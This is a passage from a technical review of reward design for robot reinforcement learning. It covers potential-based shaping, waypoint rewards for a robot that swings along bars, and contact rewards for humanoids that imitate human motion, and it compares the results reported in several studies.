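Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the discount factor can make the shaping reward negative even when the robot improves. Suppose a robot raises its posture score from 0.900 to 0.905 in one step. With γ = 0.99, its shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004. This penalty can mislead a learner whose estimates of later rewards are still poor. A robot that makes 100 decisions a second, like this one, changes its posture only slightly at each step, so the problem may come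 up often.

Leaving out the discount factor means the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, as in the example with Baloo's contacts. It adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, here 1% of the score, so the robot still has a small incentive to hold the designers' posture. This incentive was evidently too weak to keep the body at 0.6 m.

An agent can learn slowly even when the shaping potential is ideal. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid such a potential, which gives the best actions a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one. Learning still depended on the agent's initial estimates of its return. Untried actions kept looking better than the right one when these estimates were all 1, and the agent could settle on whichever poor action it tried first when they were all −1. It didn't learn the task within 100,000 steps in either case, but it learned quickly with initial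 estimates of 0.01.

Initial estimates are hard to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. The constant can create a large reward or penalty at the end of an episode, which makes this method less suitable for a task like Baloo's, where the robot has to learn which ending is better.

### Later tests of potential-based rewards

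*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with tiny magnetic robots that have to reach a target in simulated blood vessels. The direct reward was the negative of the distance to the target. A robot that ends a step 10 units away receives −10 whether it came from 12 units away or from 8. A reward for the reduction in distance gives it +2 in the first case and −2 in the second.

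Over ten runs per version, the potential-based reward sped up learning, and it worked well at every weight from a tenth to ten times the best value. Results with the direct reward varied widely, and on one open map it slowed learning compared with the sparse reward alone. Sun and colleagues also left out the discount factor. They found a larger gain in learning speed than Jeon and colleagues did, probably because their task reward was sparse. The humanoid already had a dense reward for matching the requested speed.

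Potential-based rewards have not worked with every score. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare attempts by a simulated four-legged robot for speed, stability and smoothness. They used these comparisons to train a network to score states. Rewarding the change in this score worked much better than rewarding the score itself, over five seeds on each of four terrains. But when they rewarded the change in scores from two other automated methods, learning often levelled off early or became unstable. They suspect those scores were badly structured.

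The theorem can't explain the success of *MAPL*, because the robot had no other task reward for the shaping to preserve. With the discount factor included, the shaping rewards would have cancelled and given every policy the same return from a given start, leaving the robot nothing to learn. Its task came from the small extra reward that remains when the discount factor is left out. Apart from the effects of episodes ending, this reward has the same best policy as a direct reward for the score. The large difference in results must therefore have come mainly from how easily PPO could learn from each form of reward.

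*Rewarding DINO* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to a score that a network predicts from camera images, and adds a sparse reward for success. According to the paper, the shaping guarantee does not apply because an image shows only part of the state. The shaping rewards should still cancel if the same state always produces the same image, but the score may be misleading. In a door-closing task, the score fell while the expert moved into position and rose only when the door closed.

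Other researchers have simplified the rewards for walking. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that such rewards often had more than 20 terms, and reports that fewer than ten were enough for two models of humanoid and three learning algorithms. A robot can't easily measure its own speed, so in *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) replaced the usual reward for matching a target speed with one based on the robot's onboard motion sensor. Two simulated humanoids learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience. Stiffer joint control and mirrored training data also contributed, since learning took over an hour without them.

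### Five waypoints for a swinging hand

Iwata and colleagues trained a robot with two arms, no legs and hooks for hands. It is about 1.1 m tall and weighs 19.6 kg. It has to swing along a row of bars 40 cm apart, releasing one hook at a time and catching the next bar with it. A reward for moving the hand closer to the next bar is misleading because the direct route often brings the hook up from below, where it can't catch.

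The designers therefore used five waypoints to mark out a path for the hand. The first takes the hook backwards off its bar, the next two lead it forward beneath the bars, the fourth raises it above the target bar, and the fifth brings it down round the far side. PPO had to learn how to move the rest of the body.

Let ℓ be the hand's distance from its current waypoint, divided by the distance between that waypoint and the previous one. The hand starts each leg of the path at about ℓ = 1 and finishes near 0. The waypoint reward has three terms:

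- The **position** term is cos θ − 0.25ℓ², where θ is the angle between the direction from the hand to the waypoint and the direction of that leg of the path. It is highest when the hand is close to the waypoint and approaching from the right side.
- The **progress** term is the decrease in ℓ since the previous step, limited to 0.1 either way.
- The **success** term is 1 when the hand reaches the waypoint and 0 otherwise.

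In the first stage of training, their weights were 0.64, 4 and 10. At first, the hand had to get within 3% of the leg's length to reach a waypoint. Once more than half of the 4,096 simulated robots had passed a waypoint, the program relaxed the limit for that waypoint, so the final movement didn't have to follow the path closely.

### Why a narrow rewarded region helped

Iwata and colleagues tried four versions of the position term and trained the robot three times with each, keeping the other terms the same. They measured the average number of bars the robot reached per episode.

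| Position term | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance only | Passed 0.5 bars after 1,368 training iterations on average, but final results varied widely (standard deviation 1.016) |
| Direction only | 0.257 bars after 8,000 iterations |
| Distance and direction multiplied | Passed 0.5 bars after 954 iterations and reached 2.6 after 8,000 |
| Distance and direction added | Also learned reliably and did well |

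When the reward used only distance, the robot sometimes made early progress but often ended up approaching the bar from below. A reward based only on direction gave it no clear incentive to move closer.

Multiplying distance and direction gives a positive reward only in a narrow region. Iwata and colleagues attribute the strong results to this restriction on exploration. PPO then mostly reinforces attempts that could end with the hook over the bar. However, a hand far outside the region gets little guidance. For their later experiments, they chose the version that adds distance and direction because its distance penalty guides the hand from further away.

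The gap between 0.257 and 2.6 bars is so large that even three runs per version are fairly convincing evidence that rewarding direction alone fails, but three runs are too few to show which of the two combined versions is better.

### Which terms produced the movement

In another experiment, Iwata and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the three waypoint terms, using the version of the position term that adds distance and direction.

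| Waypoint terms used | Learned to release and grasp? | Average bars reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | – |
| Position | No | – |
| Progress | No | – |
| Position and progress | No | – |
| Success | No | – |
| Position and success | Yes | 0.9 |
| Progress and success | Yes | 1.3 |
| All three | Yes | More than with either pair |

The success term was necessary but couldn't teach the movement alone, since the hand would rarely reach a waypoint by chance.

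With the position and success terms, the movement tended to stall where the reward changed little from place to place. Iwata and colleagues say the position term "behaves as a potential-based reward", but they seem to mean a potential in the physical sense, like a slope that guides the hand downhill. The position term is a direct reward, because the hand earns it at every step for being in a good place. The progress term is much closer to potential-based shaping.

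The position reward levels off near the waypoint. Before weighting, a hand heading straight for a waypoint earns 0.75 per step at the start of the leg, 0.99 with a fifth of the distance left, and 1 at the waypoint, so the last fifth adds only 0.01 per step. Continuing to the waypoint is still the better policy, because the hand earns 10 for reaching it and about three quarters of the full position reward as it starts the next leg. So this looks like a stall in learning rather than a misplaced optimum like Baloo's.

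The progress term has no such flat region, but it gives the same reward for a given decrease in distance, however far the hand is from the waypoint. A hand that covers 90% of the distance to a waypoint and stops has earned 90% of the progress reward, so this term doesn't ensure that the hand gets close enough. Because of the limit of 0.1, a hand that jerked back by 0.3 in one step would lose only 0.1, and could then earn 0.3 by returning over three steps. The penalty for fast hand movements probably makes this small loophole unattractive.

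Iwata and colleagues don't give the number of runs for each combination, so the difference between 0.9 and 1.3 bars may be due to chance. The broader finding that the robot learned only with the success term and at least one dense term is more believable because it held across all eight combinations.

### Results on the bars

After the first 4,000 training iterations, Iwata and colleagues trained the policy for another 9,000 with different reward weights and a term that discouraged excessive swinging. In a second simulator, the policy passed more than 30 evenly spaced bars in each of ten trials. On courses unlike those in training, it completed 28 of 30 reaches on a slope and 91 of 100 on a circle, although its inputs don't include the bars' positions.

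On the real robot, they describe one crossing of four bars, which required three reaches. On each reach, the hook missed at first, but the robot held on with its other hand, swung harder and caught the bar on a later attempt. It crossed without falling. They suggest that the real hooks were more slippery than the simulated ones and that the simulator simplified the contact between hook and bar.

Other parts of the reward probably caused the retries. The robot loses 70 points for a failure that ends the episode, and at every step it earns a reward proportional to the number of bars it has reached. It therefore earns more if it reaches another bar before hanging still. When Iwata and colleagues reduced the reward for reaching bars, the robot retried much less often.

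Even with the waypoints, the reward has 21 terms, most of them weighted differently in the two stages of training. The designers had no full example motion, so they used waypoints instead, but someone still had to work out how a hook should approach a bar.

### Guiding exploration without changing the reward

Iwata and colleagues inferred that their waypoints worked by restricting exploration. Two other studies tested the effect of guidance more directly by using the same reward with and without guidance.

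In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker and a four-legged robot with simple rewards for moving at a requested speed. The walker learned to drag its torso along the ground, and the four-legged robot learned to vibrate its legs. When a quarter of the stored training data came from a planner that walked properly, each robot learned a regular gait in all five runs. The walker's return was similar with and without the planner's data, so the reward hardly distinguished walking from dragging the torso. Larger shares of planner data worked less well, partly because they included too many situations that the policy couldn't reach by itself.

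In *SwingBot*, Xiong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) guided the actions of a small humanoid that also swings along bars by hooks. They specified a few key poses for releasing, swinging and catching, based on the movements of gibbons. At the start of training, the robot followed these poses. Its policy then gradually took control, and after 2,000 rounds the poses had no influence. Following the poses never earned a reward, so the robot had no incentive to stall near them.

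Xiong and colleagues used 20 seeds per version, far more than Iwata and colleagues. Without the poses, no version of the policy could complete a test of eight consecutive swings, even one that received the robot's true position and contacts from the simulator. With the poses, the final policy completed the test 61% of the time. On the real robot, 26 of 28 swings succeeded under normal conditions, and three of five attempts completed all eight. Most failures came after several swings, when the shoulder motors were too hot to deliver enough force.

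## Humanoids that needed a contact reward

Baloo learned to grasp too early when its designers rewarded contact, and it learned to lift when they rewarded an example motion instead. Some other robots needed both rewards. In several experiments with humanoids and robot hands that copy human movements, the robot copied the movement but failed at the task until its designers rewarded contact as well.

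### Human movements that don't fit the robot

Researchers often make an example motion for a humanoid by filming a person or using motion capture, which tracks the body precisely. A program then adapts the recording to the robot's proportions, a step called retargeting. All the experiments below used the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall. Because its body differs so much from an adult's, the hands in the retargeted motion may stop short of an object or pass into it.

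Even accurate positions may not show whether a robot is touching an object. *ContactMimic* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wiping a whiteboard, which looks almost the same as waving a hand just in front of it, so a robot rewarded only for matching positions can earn nearly all its reward without touching the board. Baloo avoided this problem because its soft arms closed on whatever was between them.

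### A suitcase that the robot failed to grasp

In *HDMI*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the G1 to open doors, carry boxes and move a suitcase, with a separate policy for each task. Most of the example motions came from ordinary videos. For each frame, the reference gives the positions of the robot and the object, whether they should be touching, and where on the object contact should happen.

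When the reference calls for contact, each hand or foot involved earns

exp(−d/σₚ) × min(exp((F − F₀)/σ_f), 1).

Here d is the distance from the hand to its target point, F is the contact force, F₀ is a threshold, and σₚ and σ_f set how quickly the reward changes. The first factor is highest when the hand is at the target point. The second rises with force up to the threshold and then stays at 1, so squeezing harder earns no extra reward but isn't penalised, although Weng and colleagues say the formula rewards sufficient but not excessive force.

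The program averages this reward over the hands and feet involved and gives it a weight of 5, equal to the combined weight of the four terms for copying the person's movement. The term for matching the object's motion has a weight of 2. An episode also ends if the robot loses a required contact for 25 steps.

Weng and colleagues compared the full method with a version without the contact reward, and with another that also dropped the rule about lost contact. The changes made little difference to success in most of the eight simulated tasks. The contact reward mattered in two tasks, for different reasons.

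The retargeted suitcase motion never quite established a grasp, so the robot trained without the contact reward copied it faithfully and missed. Adding the contact reward led the robot to depart from the motion far enough to take hold. The reward for moving the suitcase could not easily teach this, because the suitcase doesn't follow the hands until the robot has gripped it.

The researchers then recorded the successful robot and used that recording as a new reference. Training with it worked without the contact reward, so the reward had been making up for a flaw in the original motion. But the robot that produced the accurate reference had learned with the contact reward, so a designer who started with only the human recording would still have needed that reward or a better way to retarget the motion.

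In the other task, the robot pushed a box with L-shaped hands that had to fit over the box's edge. Without the contact reward, it often pressed its hands against the vertical side, where the contact was unstable. Policies trained with and without the reward had similar success rates if the test ignored lost contact, but the one without it did much worse if losing contact counted as failure. That stricter test favours a policy trained to keep the same contacts. Weng and colleagues made the comparison only in simulation, so it doesn't show how much the less stable contact would matter on a real robot.

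### A robot that learned to back away

In *ResMimic*, Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2025) first trained a general policy to copy about 42 hours of human movement without objects. For each new task, they trained a second policy that observes the object and adds corrections to the first one's commands.

In one task, the reference hand passed into the object. The robot followed the hand and knocked the object over, which reduced its reward and often ended the episode. The robot then learned to back away from the object, much as Minelli and colleagues' arm had kept away from its peg.

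Zhao and colleagues solved this by steadying the object with a virtual force early in training:

force = kₚ × (reference position − actual position) − k_d × velocity.

The first part acts like a spring that pulls the object towards its place in the recording, and the second damps its movement. If kₚ were 200 newtons per metre, the spring would pull an object 5 cm out of place with a force of 10 newtons. A similar formula controls its rotation. The robot can therefore bump the object without knocking it over, and has time to learn a useful grasp.

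The program gradually reduces kₚ and k_d, so the robot has to do more of the work itself until the force is gone and it faces the ordinary task. The evidence that this helps is limited because Zhao and colleagues show the effect in one example and don't report success rates with and without the force.

They also added a contact reward. For each body part that should be touching the object, the robot receives exp(−λ/f), where f is the contact force and λ is a constant. This is 0 without contact, 0.37 when f equals λ, and 0.90 when f is ten times λ. It never exceeds 1, so pressing harder adds less and less reward.

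Without the contact reward, the robot lifted a box using only its wrists and hands. This could work in the training simulator but failed in a second simulator, MuJoCo, and on the real robot. With the contact reward, the robot also held the box against its torso, as the person had done, and the lift worked in all three settings.

A likely reason is that holding a box between the wrists depends heavily on friction at two small areas, and simulators model that friction differently. Resting the box against the torso gives extra support if the friction is lower than expected. It also reduces the load on the wrists, which can carry only about 2.5 kg. The real robot carried a 4.5 kg box using its whole body. The contact reward corrected a grasp that earned high reward in one simulator but wasn't reliable elsewhere.

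The contact reward was not enough by itself. Across four MuJoCo tasks, the full method succeeded 92.5% of the time on average. A policy trained from scratch with the same reward terms never succeeded. The general policy, retrained directly with those terms, succeeded 7.5% of the time, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because the retrained policy couldn't observe the object. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten trials per task, but the gap is very large.

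### Five reward terms and a cleaner motion

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, tried to remove the flaws from the reference motion before training. Their reward has only five terms, none of them for contact. Two reward the robot for matching the reference motion of its body and the object, and the other three discourage jerky commands, joints near their limits and collisions between parts of the robot. They took the reward weights from an earlier project and didn't retune them.

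Their retargeting program places points on the person, the object and the ground, and links neighbouring points into a mesh. For each point p, it calculates

L(p) = p − the average position of p's neighbours.

It does the same for the robot, then searches for the robot pose that keeps these values as close as possible to the human ones. For example, if a person's hand is against a box, the robot's hand should be too. The search also strictly requires that the robot not pass through objects or the ground, that its joints stay within their range and speed limits, and that a foot on the ground not slide.

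Yang and colleagues compared their program with three others, using the same reward and training settings for each. The table shows the results for tasks with objects. The overlap columns measure how often and how deeply the robot, object and ground pass into one another in the reference motion.

| Retargeting program | Time with overlap | Deepest overlap | Hand contact kept | Success after training |
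|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | About 0% | 1.3 cm | 96% | 82% |
| PHC | 68% | 5.1 cm | 96% | 71% |
| GMR | 83% | 8.5 cm | 99% | 51% |
| VideoMimic | 60% | 7.5 cm | 77% | 4% |

GMR's motions kept the robot's hands in contact with the object longest, but often because the hands were inside it. Contact time alone is therefore a poor measure of a reference motion's quality, just as the number of contacts was a poor measure of Baloo's grasp.

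A trial in this test counted as a success if it avoided the conditions that end a training episode. Those conditions allowed the object to be up to 1 m or 45° away from the reference, so the 82% success rate doesn't necessarily mean that 82% of placements were accurate. But the comparison changed only the reference motions, so it is good evidence that cleaner motions make learning easier.

The same five terms worked for carrying boxes, climbing platforms and crawling over slopes, but a backflip off a wall needed changes. A person's foot bends against the wall, but the robot's rigid foot has to lie flatter to grip it. Yang and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the robot for copying the angle of the foot, and doubled the allowed error in the position of its hands and feet to half a metre. The robot then completed all five flips in a real-world test.

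Much of the design work had moved from the reward to the data. Somebody has to match points on the human body with points on the robot, and supply models of the robot, object and surroundings. To vary the position or size of a box, the program calculates a new motion for each variation, with extra conditions to stop the robot from just moving its whole body along with the box. Yang and colleagues found that varying the box only during training worked poorly with their simple reward. They acknowledge that more reward engineering might have helped, but wanted to keep the reward simple.

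This work is easier to reuse than a reward written for one task, but it relied on good motion capture and leaves noisier sources, such as video, for future research.

A later comparison suggests that the simple reward has limits. In *HumanX*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the same simulated tasks. Weng and colleagues' method, which has a contact reward, succeeded 95.8% of the time at picking up cargo and 53.1% of the time at catching and shooting a basketball. Yang and colleagues' method had a 0% success rate on both tasks. The contact reward may not explain the whole gap, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, Yang and colleagues' policy, in its original form, receives no information about the object.

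Neither method coped well with new situations. When the cargo task differed from the original recording, they succeeded only 1.8% and 0% of the time. The basic version of Wang and colleagues' method, which also rewards contact, reached 50.9%. Pushing the robot and object during training and varying their starting positions raised this to 94.5%. Rewarding the right contacts can therefore help a robot reproduce a recording, but doesn't teach it to adapt. *I-BFM* (2026) likewise criticises methods that depend on a reference trajectory for struggling after losing contact or when an object moves unexpectedly.

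### Arms and fingers with separate rewards

*EmbodyHOI* (Chawla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated G1 with two dexterous hands to open a box, lift a waffle iron, open and close a mixer, and lift and place a microwave. A program generated the example hand and object motions from text descriptions. An attempt counted as a success only if the object stayed within 2 cm and 40° of its reference throughout, and its hinge stayed within 10°.

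They compared four rewards, using five seeds.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitating the robot's reference motion only | 44.5% |
| Following the object's reference motion only | 58.2% |
| Both, with one imitation term for all 39 joints | 74.1% |
| Both, with separate imitation terms for arms and fingers | 79.3% |

The robot did worst when rewarded only for imitation, so the example motion was not enough. It did better when rewarded only for following the object, but it still had to discover how to hold it. The combined rewards guide both the movement and its result.

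Separate reward terms for the arms and fingers helped because their errors differ in size, and with one term the part with the larger errors dominates training. The separate version gives the 15 torso and arm joints a weight of 1 and the 24 finger joints a weight of 0.15. It also ends an episode if any arm or torso joint is too far off, but uses the average error for the fingers, because one misplaced finger rarely ruins a grasp.

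The reward also has a contact term, which compares where the hands touch the object with where they should. When the reference contacts were left out of the version with one imitation term, success fell only from 74.1% to 73.0%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Chawla and colleagues didn't test this change with separate arm and finger terms.

They put more effort into the reference motions, and found that a bad proxy can spoil this work too. They scored each motion by how well the robot's arms could reach the required wrist positions (lower is better). Adjusting the wrists after generating a motion gave the best median score, 0.35, but the resulting policies succeeded only 32.8% of the time. The adjustment had moved the wrists by about 33 cm without moving the fingers or object, so the wrists no longer lined up with them. Their own method corrects the wrists while generating the rest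 of the motion. Its score was worse, at 1.81, but its policies succeeded 79.7% of the time.

### Which contact, and when

Baloo's reward counted almost any contact once the chest was low enough, whereas the humanoid rewards depend on a reference that specifies which contacts the robot should make and when. In *DexMan*, Hsieh, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference matters because rewarding a hand for being close to the nearest surface often leads the policy to exploit trivial contacts instead of finding a useful grasp.

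Their own reward uses the places on the object that a person's hand came close to in a video. The reward increases as a matching point on the robot's hand approaches each place, and it is higher if the palm side faces that place than if the back of the hand does. It also increases once the object is off the table, which encourages lifting.

Without the contact reward, success fell from 27.4% to 7.2% on real videos and from 39.0% to 7.8% on AI-generated ones. Removing the reward for following the object's motion lowered success less, to 18.4% and 34.6%. These motions came from single-camera videos and were often inaccurate, so the results fit the finding that contact rewards help most when the reference is flawed.

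The formulas support the explanation, but they differ in what they specify.

| Contact reward | Part of the robot | Place on the object | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baloo's | Any | Anywhere | Chest within 35 cm of the box's height |
| Weng and colleagues | Chosen hands or feet | A target point for each | When the reference calls for contact |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chosen body parts | Anywhere | When that part is near the object in the reference |
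| Hsieh and colleagues | Points on the hands | Places near the person's hand | When the person's hand was close |
| Li and colleagues | Chosen body parts | A named part, such as a chair seat | When the reference shows contact |

All four humanoid rewards specify which body part should make contact and when. Zhao and colleagues' reward doesn't specify a place on the object, so that detail isn't always necessary. Hsieh and colleagues' reward is labelled as a contact reward but doesn't require contact. A finger held just above the right place would earn almost the full reward.

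Only Li and colleagues directly penalise contacts that the reference doesn't call for. Their main formula averages two fractions, the share of required contacts that the robot makes and the share of unwanted contacts that it avoids. With two required contacts and 20 unwanted ones, a robot that makes only the required two earns 1, while one that makes no contacts or all 22 earns 0.5. Under a simple count like Baloo's, making all 22 would earn the most.

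Li and colleagues also gave the policy the contact instructions as an input. With the same movement, the robot lifted a box when the instructions called for contact and left it untouched when they didn't. At first, the policy could ignore the instructions because each recorded movement came with only one pattern of contact, so the researchers had to add versions with the contacts switched off, the object removed or the hands further away.

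Besides specifying the contact, the humanoid studies differ from Baloo in using a reference that moves on with time, so the robot can't keep earning the reward for one stage indefinitely. If it grips the suitcase but doesn't move it, the suitcase falls behind its reference position, and the episode ends once the gap has exceeded half a metre for long enough. Baloo's contact reward had no such deadline. None of these studies tested the effect of specifying the contact on its own, which would mean training one robot on one task with the same reference and the same rules for ending an episode, and changing only whether the reward counts all contacts or just the specified ones.

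The closest comparison is between Hsieh and colleagues' method and ManipTrans, an earlier method that rewards closeness to the nearest surface. On 77 accurate motion-capture recordings, Hsieh and colleagues' method had a success rate of 44.3%, compared with 25.3% for ManipTrans. But their method controlled a whole humanoid and ManipTrans controlled only a pair of floating hands, so the contact rewards were not the only difference.

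Telling the policy when to make contact can help even without a separate contact term in the reward. *OmniContact* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave its policy target positions for the torso, hands and feet, then added a signal for whether each hand and foot should be touching the object. With recorded human motions, the signal barely changed how accurately the robot moved objects, but with motions from a simple rule-based planner, it raised success at carrying a box from 11.5% to 98.7%. Adding the object's target position reduced success to 22.5%, and adding joint angles as well reduced it to 0%, because the robot then had too little freedom to correct the planner's rough motions.
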